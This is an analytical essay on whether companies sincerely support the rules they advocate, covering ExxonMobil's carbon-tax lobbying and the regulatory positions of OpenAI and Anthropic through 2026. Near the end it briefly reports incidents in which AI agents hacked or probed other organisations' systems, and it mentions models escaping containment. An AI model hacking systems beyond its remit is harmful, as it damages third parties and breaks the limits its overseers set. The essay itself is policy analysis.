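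The same staff counted 3,292 instances of ExxonMobil reporting that it had lobbied on particular bills. Only 18 of them, or 0.55%, concerned carbon pricing. That figure needs care because carbon pricing bills are a small part of what Congress considers, and the staff's totals do not separate lobbying for the bills from lobbying against them. ExxonMobil's share was also higher than those of Chevron, Shell and BP, which all claimed to support carbon pricing too.

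Massachusetts requires lobbyists to disclose which side they took on a bill. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Under Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil lobbied against carbon tax bills*, a report by an advocacy group, found that an ExxonMobil lobbyist opposed two carbon tax bills there in 2016, including one that was revenue neutral, as the company had said a carbon tax should be. ExxonMobil may have opposed them because it wanted a single national tax rather than fifty state ones, but its lobbyist could have stayed neutral, as he did on several other climate bills. This is stronger evidence than the recording because the company was acting on real bills and had no reason to impress a recruiter.

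A company can pretend to seek votes by lobbying for a bill it knows will fail, or by describing conversations that nobody can check. An ExxonMobil spokesman wrote in 2015 that its executives had promoted the carbon tax in "countless private briefings" with members of Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had attended such a meeting, asked what the company would do if he drafted a bill, and its representatives said they would take a look at it.

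ExxonMobil's choice of allies raised more doubts. It sat on the corporate board of the American Legislative Exchange Council and gave the group hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2013 the council resolved to oppose all state and federal carbon taxes on fuels for electricity and transport. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Find Out If ExxonMobil Really Supports a Carbon Tax* reports that members of Congress who reject climate science received six and a half times as much from ExxonMobil over two elections as supporters of a carbon tax did. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends partly on the size of each group, and oil companies also support politicians for their views on drilling or taxes. A company could fake this test most easily by funding one well-known group that favours a policy and leaving a trade association to fight it.

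A company can be persuasive when it accepts a cost before the law requires it, but an internal carbon price costs the company nothing unless it changes a decision. Since 2007 ExxonMobil has included a "proxy" carbon price in its planning, which it said might approach $80 a ton in some places by 2040. The company described this as a forecast of government policy, not a recommendation. Hulac (2016), in *Exxon's complicated relationship with carbon pricing*, quotes Andrew Logan of Ceres, a group that works with investors on climate risk. Logan said that no oil company had ever given an example of a project that such a price had stopped. Companies also usually applied the price only to emissions from the project itself, and Logan estimated that emissions from transporting and burning the fuel were 10 to 15 times larger.

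It would be unfair to expect a company to pay a $40 carbon tax voluntarily while its competitors paid nothing. It would lose business to them, and total emissions might hardly fall. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone that it would be foolish to follow alone. A more reasonable test of sincerity is whether it can name an investment it gave up because it expected the rule.

The best evidence of sincerity is support that continues when a law is about to pass, because an insincere company then risks getting what it asked for. ExxonMobil has never faced that test in Congress, which has not come close to passing a carbon tax. The company did keep up its support after the embarrassment of the recording, but a tax was no more likely to pass than before. Woods told Congress in October 2021 that the company had advocated an across-the-board carbon price (Woods (2021), in *Testimony of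 Darren Woods*), and S&P Global (2021) reported another appeal for one that December. Even when a law is close to passing, a company can partly fake its support by endorsing the law in principle and finding fault with every draft.

ExxonMobil has since turned to other proposals. In November 2024 Woods called for a global system of carbon accounting, which BNN Bloomberg's *Meet the World's Most Controversial Climate Capitalist* (2024) described as a new twist on the company's support for carbon pricing. The company now proposes limits on the carbon emitted in making each unit of a product such as steel, cement or aviation fuel. ExxonMobil's *Rational and constructive policy* explains that the cost of cutting emissions would then appear in prices "rather than as an explicit tax". The company also has money at stake in this, as it estimates that its low-carbon businesses could earn about $13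 billion by 2040 if government policy is supportive and markets develop.

A company that had backed a carbon tax for more than a decade without success might well try something easier to pass, whether or not its support was sincere. The new proposals also have weaknesses that anyone can assess without knowing whether ExxonMobil was sincere. A limit on carbon per ton of steel does not limit steel production, so total emissions could still rise. Rathi and Crowley (2025), in *Is This Exxon's New Climate Delay Tactic?*, point out that the accounting system would stop counting emissions from customers' cars against the company that sold them the fuel.

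## OpenAI's calls for regulation and its lobbying, 2023 to mid-2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, asked the US Senate to require licenses for the most powerful AI systems. OpenAI has since taken positions on actual laws, and the rules it has supported are weaker than the ones Altman described. ExxonMobil said it wanted a carbon tax, but its position was never tested this way because Congress never came close to passing that tax.

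### The 2023 proposal

Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. He also wanted companies to test these models before release, let outsiders test them, and publish the results.

Altman was more definite in person. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge, Altman said he would create an agency that licensed the most capable systems and could take a licence away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as one checking that it could not copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

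The proposal would not have affected OpenAI's existing products. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and not for what models could do at the time. GeekWire (2023) reported that he also said oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. The rules would therefore not have applied to most startups at first. But the cost of reaching a given capability tends to fall, so newer companies would have reached the threshold after OpenAI already had its licence and had perhaps helped write the standards. Yandle warned in Reason of this first-mover advantage.

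Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough for health insurance. Having no equity removed one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still had investors, and Altman had reason to want it to succeed. He also pointed out in his written testimony that OpenAI capped its investors' profits, a limit it dropped when it restructured in 2025.

IBM, the other company at the hearing, asked for less regulation than OpenAI did. Its witness, Christina Montgomery, thought existing regulators could oversee AI without a new agency, and she wanted rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. IBM had a stake too, since it sold AI to businesses and a licensing system might have favoured companies with more advanced models. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, wanted an agency and a safety review like the one for new drugs.

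### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission. The EU was then writing its AI Act, which puts strict duties on systems it classes as "high risk". In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried the law would class general-purpose systems as high risk by default. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways.

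In the paper, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work, and to rely on the Act's labelling rules instead. The company also wanted to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, and it asked for exceptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, and OpenAI said it had supported that category.

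OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at policymakers' request, that the Act had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, thought the company was really asking politicians to trust it to regulate itself. He said OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum.

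The documents are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they first appear. OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT, so it had time to change its mind. The two positions are also compatible, because someone can believe that GPT-3 needed few rules and that a far more capable successor will need a licence. Later in May 2023, Altman said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. That is harder to reconcile with his testimony, though he soon withdrew the warning.

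Neither the paper nor the testimony called for restricting the products OpenAI was selling, so they can't show whether the company would accept a binding rule that affected its own plans.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 came closer to testing that. It called for extra safety checks on models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, companies' main duties would be to be able to shut their systems down, take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause a catastrophe, and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. The bill did not require a licence, so in that respect it asked for less than Altman had.

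OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that OpenAI shared the goal of safe development but that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, the most capable models. His best argument was that the bill covered chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, on which federal agencies have the most expertise. If states competed with those agencies for the few available specialists, both state and federal oversight might get worse. Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

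Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This is nearly right. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board, but did not call the safety duties themselves mistaken or impractical.

Kwon's explanation can be checked because he named three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. One gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked with companies to evaluate their models. The others concerned access to research resources and AI education. None would have made OpenAI hold a licence, or even take the reasonable care that SB 1047 required. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

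### Voluntary cooperation and the race with China

In March 2025 OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas on AI policy. It proposed that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for protection from state laws on frontier AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

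This proposal weakens the explanation Kwon gave seven months earlier. If OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 because it wanted Congress to impose similar duties nationally, it could have asked for them in this proposal. A sincere supporter of licences might have asked for less because the new administration disliked AI regulation, but that does not explain why OpenAI wanted relief from state laws before any binding federal law existed to replace them.

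Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) describes a friendly hearing about beating China, at which he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and Altman may have been rejecting only a heavy-handed system. But two years earlier he had recommended to senators that companies need a licence before releasing a model, which is a form of prior approval.

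Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri notes that the ban did not become law. OpenAI did accept some rules that year. In July it said it would sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties on general-purpose models. In August it suggested to Newsom that California treat companies as compliant with state rules if they signed the code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

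### Leading the Future

That same month, a group called Leading the Future announced it had commitments of more than $100 million to spend on American elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a single national framework for AI in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress in 2026, who had sponsored a state bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans.

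Brockman gave his own money, and the other donors had their own aims, so the group's choices do not establish OpenAI's official position. But he helps run the company, and a large donation costs far more than a speech. His donation is good evidence that he wanted to stop states from regulating frontier AI separately. It is weaker evidence about his view of federal licences, because someone can oppose fifty state laws and still want one strict national law. The group could show it wants such a law by spending as heavily on candidates who propose binding federal duties.

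### Four explanations

Some critics think Altman was insincere from the start, but they often claim both that he wanted licences to shut out competitors and that he never wanted licences at all. These charges contradict each other, because if he wanted licences to shut out competitors, he sincerely wanted them. The later record fits the first charge poorly, since a company with that aim had more reason to ask for licences as its competitors multiplied.

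The record fits the second charge better. OpenAI gave up little by asking for licences in 2023, because Congress seldom passes technology laws and the proposal exempted current models. The request also earned goodwill. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, praised Altman for calling attention to the dangers. But the request carried some risk. That September, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that included licences, and OpenAI could not be certain it would fail.

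Altman may instead have sincerely changed his mind. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If only American companies needed licences, a smaller lead would make any delay more damaging. Abiri concludes the opposite, that a lead lasting only months is not worth a permanent loss of safety. Both responses are reasonable, so an honest person could have changed their mind because of this figure.

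Competition with China had already come up at the 2023 hearing, where Senator Lindsey Graham raised it and Altman answered that safety standards would need to have global effect. By 2025 OpenAI was using the same competition to argue for fewer restrictions in the United States. The best evidence of a sincere change would be a public explanation of why the licensing proposal had been wrong. Kwon's 2024 letter was a natural place for one, but it doesn't mention licences.

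OpenAI's account is closest to the third explanation, that it supports regulation in general but has had good reasons to oppose particular bills. This fits much of the record. The company has also backed some measures, including the three federal bills and the EU's category for foundation models, though these mostly required little that it was not already doing. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI said the federal commitments it had accepted "reinforced our existing practices". A company can honestly believe that its own practices are the right standard for everyone. It is less clear why such a company would resist a law making those practices compulsory, which was Leufer's complaint.

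The remaining explanation is disagreement inside the company, but a dispute between departments cannot explain why Altman's own testimony differed between 2023 and 2025. Two former OpenAI researchers did criticise the company's opposition to SB 1047 in a letter, DailyAI reports. Staff departures might have contributed to the change in Altman's testimony, if the people who most wanted binding rules left and those who stayed met less resistance. Internal papers like those Philip Morris had to release could show whether this happened.

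OpenAI's 2025 submission is stronger evidence about whether it wanted binding licences than its better-known opposition to SB 1047. The most respectable reason for opposing the state bill was a preference for a federal law, and the submission removed that reason by proposing purely voluntary federal cooperation. Some invented percentages illustrate the difference. Suppose a reader initially gives OpenAI an even chance of wanting binding licences. A company that wanted them might still have opposed SB 1047 half the time, because it preferred a federal law, while a company that did not want them might have opposed it 90% of the time. The opposition then raises the chance that OpenAI did not want licences from 50% to 64%. If a company that wanted licences would have proposed purely voluntary federal cooperation 20% of the time, and one that did not would have done so 80% of the time, the submission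 raises the chance further, to 88%.

The calculation concerns what OpenAI wanted in 2025. It cannot show that Altman was insincere in May 2023, because the record could look the same if he had been sincere then and changed his mind later. The gap between his words and the company's lobbying is therefore good evidence that OpenAI no longer wanted licences by 2025, but only modest evidence that it never wanted them.

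### Research on the industry's influence

OpenAI's methods are common in the industry. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine information management. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

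Altman's 2023 testimony provoked a different fear, that large companies would obtain strict rules and use them against small ones. The interviews record what a small group of experts noticed and worried about, so they cannot show how often each method works or whether it changed a particular law. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding, so that officials depend less on companies for advice.

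In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue from a study of company documents and technical practices that safety research can become a lobbying tool. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu between avoiding existing law and changing future law. Encryption protects privacy, but companies can also use it to avoid existing law by arguing that data protection laws no longer apply to the data they share. Tests of dangerous capabilities can help to change future law, because companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety commitments but the science as too young to support binding ones.

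Yew and Judge quote a 2023 filing in which OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" and urged the government to help it mature. They also quote OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which told California in 2024 not to legislate too prescriptively too early, partly because the science was immature. Both statements may have been true. A test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions but too unsettled to write into a statute, and Altman had asked for a flexible system partly for this reason. The argument becomes suspicious if a company never says what result would make the tests ready to be written into law. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety work is ineffective, and their examples don't show how much regulation it has delayed.

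The evidence companies give regulators in public is easier to count. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Removing very short comments, duplicates and mass-produced letters left 2,664. They checked an AI model's accuracy against about a hundred comments they had marked by hand, then used it to extract every source the comments cited.

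The researchers found little support in these comments for the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length. Civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations also cited more sources than businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate.

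Businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters checked for self-citation, 38 made 55% of the self-citations, and those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. But 64% of the businesses' self-cited research had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% of the universities'.

Tran and colleagues think companies' sparse citations conflict with their calls for evidence-based policy. This criticism may be hasty, because a citation count does not measure the quality of evidence. A company describing its own system may know things that nobody has published, and some of the websites may hold serious technical reports. The business category also includes far more than AI developers. The study did not measure what regulators did with the comments, and companies can reach regulators in other ways, including private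 meetings like the one OpenAI's staff had in Brussels. Officials may also welcome the influence, so *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines government complicity alongside industry interference.

### Whether licensing is a good idea

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the rules both when it asked for licences and when it argued against prior approval, so neither position is strong evidence for or against licensing. People who distrusted licensing in 2023 because OpenAI supported it should not favour it now just because OpenAI's support has weakened.

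The main argument for licences is that some harms are hard to reverse. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a lawsuit after its release comes too late, whereas a licensing agency could require safeguards first. That would work only if tests could reliably detect such abilities and the agency could hire people able to judge the results. Montgomery argued at the 2023 hearing that existing regulators could act sooner than a new agency, and Hirono doubted that one licensing scheme could cover such a varied technology. These objections to the policy would be just as strong if Altman had kept campaigning for licences.

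Licences could also protect large companies from competition. If getting a licence costs $5 million, it adds 5% to the cost of training a $100 million model, but only 0.1% to the cost of training a $5 billion model. A threshold would exempt the smallest developers, but not those trying to catch up with the leaders. A government could reduce this advantage by charging fees in proportion to training costs and by barring licence holders from writing the tests for new applicants.

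## Anthropic's support for chip export controls and AI safety laws

While OpenAI was proposing voluntary cooperation instead of binding rules, its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was asking for more regulation. It has campaigned to limit sales of advanced chips to China and supported several state AI safety laws. Critics point out that both policies could hurt Anthropic's competitors, but some of those critics would profit if the policies failed.

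### Chips for China

Training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia makes most of the best ones. The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in 2022. President Trump later let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips there in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

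Anthropic's security argument is that AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He also fears that autocracies could use AI to make repression permanent. He credits export controls with much of the American lead and wants democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to their adversaries.

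Nvidia has a security argument too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy from Huawei and other Chinese companies, which will use the money to catch up. Other countries might then build their AI on Chinese chips. If Nvidia can sell to China, he argues, developers there will keep depending on American technology. Amodei thinks this reasoning treats AI like telecommunications equipment, when it is closer to nuclear weapons.

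Both companies have large sums at stake. Nvidia's accounts show about $17 billion of sales in China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors have to train weaker models, and as a large buyer of computing power it may also gain if they cannot bid for the same chips. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. That suggests its immediate gain is small, but the controls could protect its future sales. The US government also has a financial interest, since it takes a quarter of the proceeds.

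A financial interest isn't enough to refute an argument. If it were, chip export controls would be both bad, because Anthropic has an interest in supporting them, and good, because Nvidia has an interest in opposing them. Neither company's position is strong evidence about the controls, either. Suppose Anthropic would back them 95% of the time if they made the United States safer and 85% of the time if they didn't, while Nvidia would oppose them 80% of the time if they did and 90% of the time if they didn't. A reader who thought the controls had an even chance of helping should still put the chance at almost exactly 50% after hearing from both companies.

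Anthropic's refusal to sell its services to companies under Chinese control is better evidence about its sincerity. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that this costs the company significant revenue in the short term. The refusal also helps Anthropic commercially, because it makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Nvidia can hardly show its sincerity by giving up sales, since it is arguing for permission to sell.

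In July 2026 Amodei also said that he did not support a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he admitted a ban would shield American companies from competition but said "that has never been my goal". Declining to support a rule that would profit his company is some evidence of good faith. But according to Quartz (2026), he instead wanted measures including tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would hold back many of the same competitors.

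The dispute over chip controls depends on facts such as how many chips reach China despite the controls and how soon Chinese factories could make chips as good as Nvidia's. Examining Anthropic's and Nvidia's motives can't establish these facts. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate as Anthropic's head of national security policy, quoted a speech in which Xi Jinping admitted that China lacked "key core technologies" and urged it to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Anthropic can cite the speech as a sign that the chip shortage hurts China, but Nvidia can reply that it shows China intends to end the shortage by making its own chips.

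They could both be right. Suppose the controls set China back by two years but leave it self-sufficient ten years from now. That would be a good trade-off if the next two years matter most, as Amodei believes, but a poor one if the competition will last for decades. Judging the controls therefore requires a view on how fast AI will advance, and Anthropic's forecasts of that deserve some skepticism too.

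### SB 53 and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's support for safety laws raises a different suspicion, that it wants to burden smaller American companies. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it and a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents.

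In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, arguing that the company uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A leaked draft of a presidential order likewise attributed laws such as SB 53 to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" (*Here's the Draft Trump Executive Order on AI*).

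Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He said that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard, but had opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because it offered no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. He also said that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This argument works for startups that build products on Claude, but not for those that train competing models.

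The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. In a post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and give smaller competitors an advantage. If so, its proposals are the opposite of rules that raise rivals' costs. Chip controls do not fit that description, because they restrict Chinese companies of every size and help the leading American ones. SB 53, which he gave as an example, needs a closer look.

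### What SB 53 asks of large and small companies

The law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) creates three groups of developers, using one threshold for computing power and another for revenue. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, used to train a single model.

| Developer | Main duties | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|
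| Has not trained a model above the computing threshold | None | None |
| Has trained one, but had revenue of $500 million or less last year | Publish basic facts about new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, and make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | None under the law's penalty clause |
| Has trained one, and had revenue above $500 million last year | All of these, plus publish and follow a safety plan, summarise risk assessments, and report on risks from models used inside the company | Up to $1 million per violation |

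In August, Amodei said that SB 53 "completely" exempted companies below the revenue threshold. That is wrong for those that have trained a frontier model, though there are few of them. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier draft of the bill, put the cost of training such a model in the high tens of millions of dollars and named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done it. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic also supported, uses the same revenue and computing-power thresholds.

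The exemptions help competition but may reduce safety. California's legislators wrote in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic (2025) also warned that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models.

Among the companies the law does cover, compliance costs favour the largest. Suppose the full duties cost $3 million a year in staff, lawyers and outside testing. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. For Anthropic it would be less than 0.005%, based on the annual revenue rate of $65 billion reported by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* But even 0.6% is unlikely to drive a company out of business. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues more generally that a developer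 able to afford an enormous training run can usually afford the scrutiny that comes with it.

The same figures count against Amodei's claim that such laws slow down the leading companies. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic earns enough in about eight minutes to pay the maximum fine for a violation. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

Anthropic did not have to change much to comply with SB 53. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described it in similar terms. Anthropic therefore gave up little by endorsing the bill, just as OpenAI gave up little by supporting federal measures that matched its own practices. SB 53 might also have given Anthropic a small advantage over large competitors that had disclosed less. But unlike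 those federal measures, it made the practices compulsory, and Anthropic argued that competition might otherwise tempt companies to abandon them.

That benefit is limited because each company writes the plan it has to follow. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, complained that the plan was weaker than Anthropic's voluntary safety policy and contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. He added that Anthropic had since dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's reading is right, the law requires less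 of Anthropic than its endorsement suggested.

A stricter law than SB 53 might not have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, finds that modest state bills modelled on industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. Amodei has said that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Anthropic's correspondence with legislators could confirm this.

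A small company that grows takes on the full duties the year after its revenue passes $500 million. This gives it time to prepare, and complying costs too little to be a reason for staying small. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue was already $1 billion in early 2025, so a company growing along the same path would avoid the full duties until it was a serious competitor, which supports Amodei's account. But training keeps getting cheaper, so more small companies will cross the computing threshold. From 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, though it cannot make the changes itself.

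The heavier rules that Anthropic now wants could protect established companies more. In his June essay, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing of powerful models and giving the government power to block them. Sacks called this "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues. A challenger might face the full tests just as it caught up, while the leaders kept selling models that had already passed, much as Marlboro stayed on sale while new tobacco products waited for review. Amodei answers that models behind the frontier would face easier tests. Whether this is enough depends on how long the full tests take. A two-week test would hardly matter, but a six-month test might leave the challenger's model out of date.

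### The investors who oppose regulation

Many opponents of these laws also have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in many technology startups, led some of the resistance to SB 1047, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. Andreessen Horowitz also helps fund the election group Leading the Future. If a safety law would delay or burden the companies these firms invest in, the firms gain by stopping it, whether or not the law is good for the public.

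Two Andreessen Horowitz executives argued that many state AI bills may violate the US Constitution by interfering with trade between states. Lawyers can assess that argument without trusting the firm, but legislators should give less weight to any unpublished figures from investors about what a law would cost their startups.

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic can afford to comply with complex rules and that a ten-person startup cannot. Regulation often does burden small companies more, but SB 53 places no obligations on a ten-person startup unless it has trained a model costing tens of millions of dollars. A rule that favours large companies can also still be worth having. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably find it easier than small restaurants to comply with safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants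 and the public is better off with the rules.

### The draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying the bill represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June.

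Amodei's essay set out the main proposals in June 2026. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported Anthropic's position on state laws that month. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes much of the company's draft bill.

| Issue | Anthropic's position in June | The October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from the first three |
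| Who can block it | The government, with protection against political abuse | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that certify themselves and that AI companies may pay |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 |

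Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the figures for deaths and damage came from California law. They do come from that law, SB 53, but it uses them to define the risks companies must plan for. The draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model, and also requires the danger to be imminent. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

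The technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) rejects the whole bill in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calling it "remarkably self-serving" and saying it would allow AI models to risk killing dozens of people without penalty. The claim about penalties is overstated, because the threshold limits the government's power to block a model, and Cimino said that companies would remain liable for harm. Merchant is more convincing when he says that none of the summer's incidents, in which AI agents hacked or probed other organisations' systems, would have let the government intervene. The test concerns future danger, so an incident could count even if nobody was hurt, but officials would struggle to prove that most of these hacks showed an imminent mass-casualty risk.

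Calvin objected that the draft's instructions to judges cover the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Suppose blocking a model would cost everyone a total of $2 billion, while leaving it available would carry a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 billion, so the model should be blocked. A judge is unlikely to ignore the danger entirely, since it is the reason for the case, but the instructions include only the smaller loss. Calvin also thought the draft could make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

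Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wants the government to be able to block a model before arguing the case in court, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. He adds in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

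Anthropic defends the court procedure on the grounds that officials could abuse the power to halt a model. It had reason to worry, since the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. But a narrower clause could have dealt with this, for instance by letting the government block a model for two weeks and then requiring it to persuade a judge. Fear of abuse is also a poor explanation for letting evaluators certify themselves. The court procedure and the self-certification are better evidence that business interests influenced the draft than the fact that Anthropic wrote it.

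Hashim, although a critic, found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in Congress, in its rules on company security and in its handling of models that escape containment or automate AI research. But the draft would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak. This made the draft's override of state laws more serious.

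Sacks and the draft's critics both accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, but Sacks fears strict rules that shut out small companies, while the critics, like many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, fear weak rules. Sacks's charge has little support in the text of SB 53, a good deal less than the critics' charge has in the text of the October draft.

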